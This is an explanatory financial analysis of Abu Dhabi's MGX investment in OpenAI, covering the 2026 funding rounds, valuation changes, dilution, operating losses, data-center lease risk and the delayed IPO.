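The Middle East item of August contrasted returns on AI companies with rising costs at home, and the two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI has customers all over the world, so a drone strike on a data center in Abu Dhabi would do little to its sales in Ohio or Japan and should barely affect the price of MGX's OpenAI shares. G42 and its lenders would bear the loss on the building. In that sense, the OpenAI stake spreads Abu Dhabi's risk, as a sovereign fund's investments are supposed to.

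A lease works differently, because Abu Dhabi loses the rent that OpenAI saves. Suppose OpenAI drops a contract worth $1 billion a year. If MGX owns 2% of OpenAI, its share of the saving is $20 million, while the landlord loses $1 billion of rent, minus whatever it saves on running costs. Even a 4% stake, near the top of the plausible range, would raise MGX's share to only $40 million. Abu Dhabi therefore has much more at stake in OpenAI as a customer than as an investment, at least for a contract of that size.

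Sheikh Tahnoon has an interest in both OpenAI's shares and its rent, because he chairs MGX and controls G42. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which has more than $1 trillion. He can weigh a lower rent for OpenAI against the value of its shares, or agree to invest on the understanding that OpenAI will lease data center space. There is no public evidence of such a bargain, but OpenAI's November agreements covered investment, energy and government use.

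How much G42 would lose on an empty building depends on the market for computing power. While chips are scarce, G42 could probably rent the space to another tenant, perhaps Microsoft, and the loss would last only a few months. If demand for AI fell, OpenAI's revenue and valuation would fall too, and both OpenAI and other tenants would want fewer data centers. MGX would then lose money on its OpenAI shares at the same time as G42 lost rent.

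The OpenAI stake therefore protects Abu Dhabi against a war in the Gulf but not against a slump in AI, and the campus would add to its losses in a slump. Oil income would offset some of those losses, as long as tankers can sail. Qatar had less of this protection in 2026 because its gas was stuck behind the strait.

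## Did Gulf investors put more money into OpenAI after August?

Yes, at least one did. MGX bought shares in the first part of OpenAI's autumn funding round. That part raised $11 billion on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nobody has published how much MGX paid, and no other Gulf fund has announced a purchase. OpenAI had originally asked for $30 billion at a higher price. It later cut its target to $20 billion and was still trying to raise the rest in early December.

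### What came of the January request

In January Sam Altman visited the Middle East to line up investors for a round of $50 billion or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). That was the target for the whole round, though some headlines made it sound like the amount he was seeking from the Gulf alone.

The round that closed in March raised far more, and almost all of it came from outside the Gulf. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion, or 90%. MGX, the only Gulf investor OpenAI named, could have supplied at most about 7%. Amazon and Nvidia also had an unusual reason to invest. OpenAI spends much of its money on cloud computing and chips, so they could expect some of their investment to come back as sales.

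Altman got roughly the valuation he wanted. The March investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment, below the range he had sought, and at $852 billion after it, above that range.

### Why OpenAI came back for more

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June and at first expected to list in 2026, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). On 12 September, Altman told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The company later said it would wait until at least 2027 because of its focus on AI safety. Within days of Altman's remark, several newspapers reported talks about another private round.

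A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. OpenAI's spending makes that plausible. Paktechstan, which published Faisal's article, also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, $3.75 billion a month, $30 billion would last eight months and $11 billion about three. Deutscher cites another report in The Information that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments in July.

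The delay may have created a funding gap, because Amazon's conditional $35 billion from the March round depends partly on the listing. The $30 billion OpenAI sought in the autumn would have covered most of that sum, but no source says OpenAI chose the amount for this reason.

### A price without a lead investor

Investors approached OpenAI first, offering to buy at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* put the figure at "$1.2 trillion or more". According to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion because of demand for Codex and the quality of its newest models.

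By the end of September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money. It presented this price as fixed and had no lead investor, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. Normally a lead investor negotiates the valuation and the others follow. Because the lead's own money is at stake, the others have some assurance that somebody has examined the accounts and argued about the price. Without a lead, each investor has to judge the price alone, and the company finds out whether it has asked too much only when investors place their orders.

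On 5 October Bloomberg reported that MGX was discussing a consortium of UAE funds that might invest up to $10 billion, alongside the American asset manager BlackRock. The University of California's endowment and two existing shareholders, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, had also held talks. MGX had reason to bring in partners, since $10 billion would have used up its whole budget for a year and Anthropic's IPO was approaching.

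### From $30 billion to $11 billion

The timing was poor because the Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October and then began to fall, and two days later the Financial Times published its correction of OpenAI's revenue figure.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's target | Valuation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | None yet | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion wanted | Investors approached OpenAI |
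| End of September | $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | OpenAI set a fixed price |
| By 23 October | $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI lowered the price |
| 30 October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Investors' deadline passed |
| 6 November | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | The first $11 billion arrived |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | The Financial Times reported an extended deadline |

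*OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) linked the lower price to the sell-off in AI shares. Measured by the Nasdaq, the sell-off was too small to explain the whole cut. The index was 7.8% below its record on 30 October, while OpenAI had already cut its price by 11% a week earlier. But AI companies fell further than the index, so the market may account for more of the cut than this comparison suggests.

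The target was cut to $20bn on 30 October, the deadline for investors to commit. The Financial Times reported that some investors had reduced their orders. The newspaper expected UAE investors, including MGX, to be the largest backers, with Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also taking part (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic's IPO because the two companies were raising money from many of the same investors.

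On 6 November investors wired the first $11 billion. Bloomberg's sources named no backers, but two unnamed investors told Reuters that MGX and SoftBank had taken part (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). Their account is good evidence, though weaker than Abu Dhabi's official announcement of MGX's purchase in 2025.

### Did the round reach $15 billion?

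On 12 November, according to a social media post, CNBC reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. The post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), is the only trace of that report. It names no investors, so the Emirati share of the money can't be worked out from it.

Later reporting doesn't support the higher figure. On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, put the amount secured at about $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had given investors more time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) had given the same figure on 31 October, so the newspaper's sources counted little or no new money in the month between. CNBC may have counted promises that investors had not yet paid.

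There was no sign by early December that the round had closed. OpenAI hoped to sell some of the remaining shares to wealthy individuals, but one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest.

### How much did the UAE investors pay?

The consortium was supposed to be the largest participant. If it was, and if it, SoftBank and the four American firms supplied the whole $11 billion, the consortium must have paid at least a sixth, or about $1.8 billion. The minimum would be lower if other investors took part, which is quite possible.

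If the UAE funds had paid the full $10 billion they had discussed, only $1 billion would have been left for SoftBank and everyone else. That is hard to believe, because SoftBank alone had promised $30 billion in March. The UAE funds therefore probably paid well under $10 billion. They may have cut their order, as other investors did, or they may be paying in stages.

A reasonable guess for the amount invested is roughly $2 billion to $8 billion. Each $1 billion buys 0.08% of OpenAI at this valuation, so $8 billion would have bought only 0.64%. If other Emirati funds joined the consortium, some of those shares belong to them rather than to MGX.

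MGX probably still increased its percentage. It probably owned less than 4% of OpenAI, so it would have needed to buy less than $440 million of shares in an $11 billion sale to keep its percentage from falling.

### Which valuation is the right one?

Reports disagree about the low end of OpenAI's asking price. Two investors cited by Reuters put it at $1.5 trillion, while the Financial Times reported at least $1.4 trillion. Timing explains the gap better than the difference between pre-money and post-money valuations does. OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion in mid-September, when it was responding to an approach from investors, and asked for $1.4 trillion two weeks later, when it had shares to sell. Adding $30 billion to a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion would give only $1.43 trillion.

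The final price was 11% below the formal offer and 17% below what OpenAI had first hoped for. The two sides started $300 billion apart and settled $50 billion above the investors' opening figure, so the investors got most of what they wanted.

It is also unclear whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the money raised in the round. International Business Times described it in October as a pre-money valuation. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) cites the Financial Times, which had sources close to the deal, as calling it post-money, so post-money is more likely. Some doubt remains because the first investors needed a price per share on 6 November, when nobody knew how much the round would raise. A pre-money valuation gives that price directly, whereas a post-money one requires an assumption about the total.

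If the $1.25 trillion valuation is post-money and the round reaches $20 billion, OpenAI was worth $1.23 trillion before the new cash. The cut from $1.4 trillion would then be $170 billion instead of $150 billion. The distinction hardly matters for MGX, since it changes the number of shares a given sum buys by less than 2%.

### What did OpenAI sign in Abu Dhabi?

On 2 November, three days after the investors' deadline and four days before the first money arrived, Altman was in Abu Dhabi to sign four agreements. They cover work ranging from government permits to Mubadala's investments, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (The National, 2026) also mentions schooling. Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, met Altman and witnessed the signing.

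The most prominent agreement is a multiyear partnership between OpenAI, G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform that coordinates AI agents across a company's operations, and that it described itself as the first energy company to do so.

No source reports that the UAE funds invested in return for these agreements, or that OpenAI signed them to get the investment. Al-Monitor comes closest, noting that OpenAI was seeking money from Middle Eastern investors at the time. The dates alone are weak evidence of a bargain. ADNOC announced its partnership at ADIPEC, a large energy conference that Abu Dhabi holds every autumn, so the conference probably determined the timing.

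The agreements also look too small to have been the deciding reason for an investment of several billion dollars. Nobody has published their value, but even a contract worth $500 million a year, very large for one customer, would add 1% to annualized revenue of $50 billion. The agreements may matter more as advertising, if other oil companies follow ADNOC's example.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI would get the option to lease newly developed computing capacity in the region as part of the funding deal, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI seeks $20 billion after cutting funding target, FT says*. Whether the final contracts include the option is not public.

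An option would let OpenAI take the space if it needed more computing power, without having to. That would suit a company that had paused its leasing plans in the UAE in September. The landlord would carry more of the risk, because it might build space that OpenAI never leases. Unless the rent is high enough to make up for this, the Emiratis would in effect be paying more for their shares than Coatue or Sequoia, which only had to supply cash.

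But the option would also give Abu Dhabi a better chance of keeping OpenAI as a customer. That puts the UAE funds in much the same position that Amazon and Nvidia were in as investors in March, since Abu Dhabi also has something to sell to OpenAI.

### Confidence or need?

MGX plausibly bought because it believed in OpenAI's growth. It accepted a valuation 47% above March's after the revenue dispute, so it was not relying on the inflated $70 billion. OpenAI could cite 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying customers. It told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times the figure for 2026. An investor who believed that forecast would have little reason to hold back because of a bad month for technology shares.

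But MGX has bought in every major round, so its participation reveals little about what it thought of one summer's revenue. Asking for more shares while others were asking for fewer would have been a stronger sign of confidence, but the limited evidence suggests that the consortium paid less than it had first discussed.

The evidence that OpenAI needed Gulf money is stronger. Even if the UAE funds paid only $2 billion, they supplied 18% of the cash that arrived in November, more than twice their largest possible share in March. Amazon, Nvidia and BlackRock were not among the participants the Financial Times expected. The financial adviser who found no interested clients also described "lots of arm twisting" with OpenAI's existing investors, which include MGX, though the adviser didn't name it.

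Other investors were frustrated by how little OpenAI revealed about its finances and worried about how fast it was spending, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay, compared with roughly $567 million at Anthropic. A state fund that expects to hold its shares for many years can tolerate such losses more easily than a venture firm that has to return money to its own investors.

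Gulf investors did not fill the round, however. OpenAI ended November $19 billion short of its original target, a sum that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority could have covered alone. OpenAI relied on Emirati money, but the Emiratis were willing to supply only part of what it needed, and at a lower price than it had asked.

They could also have had good reasons to buy at a price they thought too high. If the consortium invested $5 billion and overpaid by 10%, it would lose $500 million. A lease worth $1 billion a year would bring in that much in six months, before running costs. An American venture firm has no building in Abu Dhabi to lease out, so its decision to invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation is arguably better evidence of confidence in OpenAI's revenue than MGX's is.

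Two investors doubted that the price would last and told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improved, according to Faisal. If it did list below that, MGX would have done better to wait for the IPO, unless it wanted the lease as much as the shares.

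## How much does the revenue growth add to the value of the stakes?

The revenue growth had added nothing to the paper value of an OpenAI stake by August, but by November it more than explained a 44% rise in the share price. A 1% stake was worth $8.5 billion after the March round and the same on 13 August, although annualized revenue had risen by two-thirds. It was worth about $12.3 billion once the first money from the autumn round arrived on 6 November. That figure may already be too high, because investors agreed to the price while OpenAI was forecasting annualized revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year, and revenue then stayed at $50 billion.

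### How a private stake gets a new price

A listed company's share price adjusts to news within minutes, but OpenAI's shares are revalued only when there is a funding round or a share sale, or when an owner's accountants make a new estimate.

The accountants have to estimate what a buyer would pay on the date of the accounts. They usually start from the latest deal and adjust for what has happened since, such as higher revenue or a fall in the shares of similar companies. MGX could therefore have raised its own estimate in August without waiting for a new funding round. It would have had to justify the increase, because OpenAI was buying back employees' shares at the March valuation that month. MGX has not published its estimate.

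An investor's accounts can also move in the opposite direction from the share price. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI added $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the September quarter of 2026, after reducing it by $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. In 2025 Microsoft's accounts reflected its share of OpenAI's losses rather than the market price of the shares, so it recorded a large loss on OpenAI just before investors paid a record price for employees' shares.

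The shares of listed companies that depend on OpenAI reacted much faster to the autumn's news than OpenAI's own share price did. On 8 October, when the Financial Times corrected the $70 billion revenue figure, Nvidia fell about 3% and Oracle more than 5.5%, according to Bao (鲍), in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差，AI板块遭重创，甲骨文跌逾5%，应用光电跌超10%*. OpenAI lowered its asking price two weeks later. In early December the report of flat revenue triggered a sell-off of technology shares in Asia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026). But OpenAI's latest share price still dated from 6 November, so the paper value of MGX's stake did not yet reflect the December report.

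### What buyers paid for a dollar of revenue

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annualized revenue. Buyers accept a high multiple when they expect revenue to grow quickly, because the same price will be a smaller multiple of later revenue.

| Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | About $6 billion | 26 | 39% |
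| March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 35.5 | 48% |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | $40 billion | 21.3 | 34% |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 | 38% |

The last column gives the revenue growth a buyer would need to earn 15% a year for five years, if the multiple fell to 10 by the end and OpenAI issued no more shares. Multiples normally fall as growth slows, and 10 is still high for a large company. The 2024 valuation comes from *IT’S OFFICIAL* (Mathews, 2024). The revenue figure beside it is OpenAI's rate at the end of that year, roughly $6 billion according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026).

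OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by more than 48% between March and August alone, so growth of 48% a year for five years may be less demanding than it sounds. Investors who bought in March paid a price that valued OpenAI at only 17 times the revenue it reached in the autumn.

The August multiple of 21.3 is low mainly because it divides an old price by new, higher revenue. No outside investor is known to have bought at that multiple, and the sellers in OpenAI's buyback were employees who may have wanted cash. Benzinga calculated at the time that a listing at $1 trillion would value OpenAI at about 25 times its annualized revenue, also the multiple investors paid in November.

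The August multiple would be higher if OpenAI's revenue was lower than Bloomberg reported. According to Bao, documents that OpenAI gave investors in October put annualized revenue at about $30 billion at the end of July, which would make the multiple 28.4. That revenue is closer to what OpenAI's growth figures imply for the end of June. With either revenue figure, the multiple had fallen since March.

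OpenAI's November valuation of 25 times revenue was in line with that of its closest rival, Anthropic. Anthropic sold its IPO shares at about 23 times its last published annualized revenue, though that revenue figure was gross and three months old.

Over two years, revenue growth accounts for nearly all of the rise in OpenAI's valuation. Annualized revenue and the valuation both grew about eightfold between October 2024 and November 2026, so the ratio of valuation to revenue barely changed. That ratio matters much more over shorter periods. Revenue doubled between March and November, but the valuation rose only 47% because buyers paid 30% less for each dollar of revenue.

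The November price depended partly on revenue OpenAI had not yet earned. An investor who believed OpenAI's forecast of $70 billion for the end of the year was paying about 18 times that figure. If the next buyers offered 18 times the actual $50 billion, they would value OpenAI at roughly $890 billion, and shares bought in March would be worth only 3% more than they cost. Buyers may well pay a higher multiple, especially if growth picks up again, but one disappointing quarter could erase most of the gain since March.

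### What $1 billion would have become

MGX's payments are secret, so its gains can't be calculated, but it is possible to calculate how the value of each $1 billion invested at a particular deal's price has changed.

An investor who put in $1 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, got 0.637% of OpenAI. Each later round reduced that percentage. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a post-money valuation of $300 billion, so earlier owners kept 260/300 of the company, or 86.7%. The March 2026 round brought in $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion and left earlier owners with 730/852, or 85.7%. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had announced that valuation a month before the round closed. If the autumn round reaches $20 billion at a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, earlier owners will keep 1,230/1,250, or 98.4%.

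Multiplying 0.637% by those three fractions gives 0.465%, and 0.465% of $1.25 trillion is $5.8 billion. The table shows the same calculation for a buyer in the October 2025 employee share sale and one in the March round.

| $1 billion invested in | Valuation | First percentage | Percentage after the autumn round | Value in August 2026 | Value in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | 0.637% | 0.465% | $4.0 billion | $5.8 billion |
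| October 2025 | $500 billion | 0.200% | 0.169% | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 0.117% | 0.115% | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion |

OpenAI's valuation rose eightfold over the two years, but because of dilution, the oldest investment in the table grew less than sixfold. The gain also depends heavily on the date of purchase. A fund that put $1 billion into each of the three deals would have made a paper gain of $6.4 billion, three-quarters of it from the first. MGX took part in all three deals, but if it spent most of its money in March 2026, its overall gain is much closer to 44% than to sixfold.

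The example leaves out several things that could change the results:

- **Employee shares.** OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, and new ones dilute everybody else. If they added 2% a year, the October 2024 investment would be worth about $5.6 billion instead of $5.8 billion.
- **The restructuring of October 2025.** Investors in the older rounds held claims on a company with capped profits, and OpenAI exchanged these for ordinary stock. The example assumes that the exchange left everyone's percentage unchanged. Kaohoon International's *OpenAI CFO Dismisses Near-Term IPO Rumors, Emphasizes Strategic Growth* mentions a broader deal with Microsoft at the same time, and its effect on smaller investors isn't public.
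- **Special terms.** Investors in private rounds often get extra rights, such as getting their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold. A valuation that multiplies the price of those shares by the total number of shares can overstate what ordinary ones are worth.
- **Unpaid commitments.** OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and $35 billion of it depends on conditions that Amazon set. If that money never arrives and the $1.25 trillion doesn't count the shares set aside for it, all three results rise by about 4%. The employee sale has the opposite problem. SoftBank still owed $22.5 billion of its 2025 investment at the time, and if the $500 billion valuation ignored those shares, the October 2025 investment would be worth just under $2 billion.

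The $1.25 trillion may also be a pre-money valuation. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites a CNBC report that it excludes the new money, and Ehsan writes that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, confirmed this in a television interview. Friar's statement is better evidence than the Financial Times account that suggested otherwise. This would make little difference to the three results, which would then be $5.9 billion, $2.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

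### Losses and commitments

Shareholders own what is left after a company pays its staff, suppliers and lenders, and at OpenAI nothing is left yet. Press reports put its operating loss at $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $12.3 billion in the second and $13.5 billion in the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Implied costs | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
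| First | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $15.0 billion | $1.63 |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $19.0 billion | $1.84 |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | $23.5 billion | $1.35 |

The loss grew in both the second and third quarters, but in the third it grew more slowly than revenue. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion that quarter, its fastest growth of the year, while costs rose by $4.5 billion. The third-quarter loss includes stock-based pay, which uses no cash. If the figures for the earlier two quarters exclude it, the improvement was larger than the table shows.

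OpenAI expects to lose about $280 billion in total by 2030, according to Bao. Existing shareholders don't have to cover those losses, but their percentages shrink if OpenAI sells shares to do so. Raising $280 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion would give new investors 18% of the company, and a 1% stake would fall to 0.82%. At half that valuation, new investors would get 31%. The real dilution should be smaller because OpenAI has already raised part of the money and can borrow some of the rest, but its bank credit line was only about $4.7 billion in March.

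OpenAI's chip and data center commitments are harder to judge. They total more than $665 billion, which is over 13 years of revenue at the current rate, but they stretch over many years, and nobody outside the company knows how many OpenAI could cancel or postpone. Its plans have shrunk before. Ghaffary reported in February that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, after previously speaking of committing more than $1.4 trillion.

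OpenAI's revenue forecasts, $105 billion for 2027 and more than $280 billion for 2030, would cover that $600 billion. With steady growth in between, revenue from 2026 to 2030 would total around $770 billion, leaving about $170 billion for salaries, marketing and everything else. If revenue from 2027 onward came in 30% below the forecasts, the five-year total would not cover the computing.

A revenue shortfall can hurt shareholders more than it first appears, mainly because OpenAI may have already promised to pay for the data centers. Its costs would then stay roughly the same when sales disappoint, and nearly all of the missing revenue would add to its losses. Suppliers that own OpenAI shares, such as Nvidia and Amazon, may be willing to renegotiate, because pressing for payment could damage their own investments.

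### Cheaper models, Chinese rivals and safety

Prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and mid-August, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data, cited by Benzinga. A seller that cuts its price by a quarter has to sell a third more to keep the same revenue.

Part of the pressure comes from China. The delivery company DoorDash and the rental site Airbnb have begun using Chinese models to reduce their AI bills, and Semafor reports that cost-conscious customers are turning to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic has also responded by dropping a planned price increase for its Sonnet 5 model and launching Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, its top model. OpenAI customers who want to pay less therefore have a non-Chinese option as well.

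Lower prices are more dangerous for OpenAI's profit than for its revenue. As the summer showed, they don't necessarily hurt revenue. Suppose a seller earns $1 for text that costs 60 cents to produce, leaving 40 cents. If the price falls by 25% and the cost by 20%, the seller earns 75 cents, spends 48 cents and keeps 27 cents. It then has to sell 48% more text to make the same profit, which requires more chips.

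Safety problems can also reduce revenue by keeping a product off the market. Bao reports that OpenAI suspended the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because the model did not meet the company's internal safety standards. The suspension may partly explain the flat revenue in October, although no source attributes the slowdown to it. Releasing an unsafe model could have cost shareholders much more than a few weeks of lost sales.

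The legal risk includes competition law. The US Federal Trade Commission was already examining big technology companies' AI deals during the autumn round, according to 24/7 Wall St. Amazon and Nvidia supplied $80 billion of the March round. If regulators made such investments harder, OpenAI would depend more on investors like MGX, which could then demand a lower price for new shares. That lower price would reduce the value of the shares MGX already owns.

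### Can growth absorb the losses?

OpenAI's managers have answered doubts about its finances by pointing to demand. After reports in the spring that the company had missed targets, CFO Friar spoke of "a vertical wall of demand" and said it was beating its plan at the highest level, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). Friar also admitted that OpenAI had not met every target. The optimism looked justified over the following months, as enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July alone (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

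The second part of the argument is that each answer gets cheaper to produce. OpenAI said in August that it had cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20% and raised the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%. It has also developed its own chip with Broadcom for running models. In its March announcement, OpenAI described a cycle in which better infrastructure and models lower costs, cheaper and better products bring in revenue, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure.

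The cycle is plausible, and the third quarter somewhat supports it because the loss per dollar of revenue fell by more than 25%. But one good quarter is weak evidence. The argument also depends on continued growth, and OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November while its spending commitments remained.

Even if OpenAI fully succeeds, the November buyers might earn only an ordinary return for such a risky investment. Suppose OpenAI reaches $280 billion of revenue in 2030 and investors then pay 10 times revenue, valuing it at $2.8 trillion. After 18% dilution to cover the losses, shares bought at $1.25 trillion would have gained 83% in four years, or 16% a year. At 5 times revenue, they would have lost 8%, though an investor from October 2024 would still have more than five times the original money. MGX could therefore still profit on its older shares after a good deal of disappointment,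 but to do well on those it bought in November, it needs OpenAI to come close to its forecast and investors to stay enthusiastic about AI.

### Waiting for the IPO

None of these paper gains gives a fund cash. In early November 2025 Friar said OpenAI was not planning an IPO in the near term. Within weeks of OpenAI's confidential filing in June 2026, the press reported that it might wait until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. According to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026), that report hurt SoftBank. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, but after Altman's remarks in September, Estrada put the date at 2027 or later.

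Altman gave safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO. An AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning about the technology's dangers, and Altman said that OpenAI had work to do on safety with governments and the rest of the industry. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns. Garfinkle noted that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI by then and that their exit appeared "far on the horizon". The valuation can't be the whole explanation for the delay, because by mid-September investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, more than Altman had reportedly been waiting for.

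The delay probably surprised few professional investors. In August, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a 2026 listing at only 17%.

If OpenAI listed in June 2027, the usual waiting period of about six months would probably keep MGX from selling its shares until the end of that year, almost two years after the Iran war began. A fund whose government needed money in 2026 would have to raise it from other sources.

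MGX doesn't seem to be in that position, since it was still buying OpenAI shares in November. Its Anthropic shares are already listed, so they will probably be easier to sell. The delay would hurt Qatar more, but Qatar has no known direct stake in OpenAI. Other governments that invested through MGX's fund may also have to wait, depending on the fund's terms.

A fund that did need the money could try to sell privately. OpenAI's known share sales have let its staff sell. They range from SoftBank's $1.5 billion offer of November 2024, listed among earlier news in The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Closes Record $122 Billion Funding Round at $852 Billion Valuation*, to the $7 billion buyback of August 2026. A 2% stake would be worth $25 billion, more than three times that buyback. OpenAI would probably also have to approve the buyer, since unlisted companies usually restrict who can own their shares. It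 would have little reason to help while it was struggling to sell its own shares.

Investors could borrow against their shares instead of selling them. SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan in March, partly to invest more in OpenAI, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates*. But lenders usually offer far less than unlisted shares are worth, and the borrower still owes the money if the shares fall.

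MGX could also sell some of its own OpenAI shares to the fund it manages for outside investors. That would bring cash to Abu Dhabi without a new shareholder on OpenAI's books. MGX would be on both sides of the deal, so the outside investors would want an independent valuation. There is no sign that MGX has tried this.

A fund that sells some of its shares privately at a discount could lose more on paper than it receives in cash. Suppose a fund owns 2% of OpenAI and sells a tenth of its shares, worth $2.5 billion at the November price, for 20% less. It receives $2 billion. If its accountants then apply the sale price to the shares it kept, the value of those shares falls by $4.5 billion, from $22.5 billion to $18 billion.
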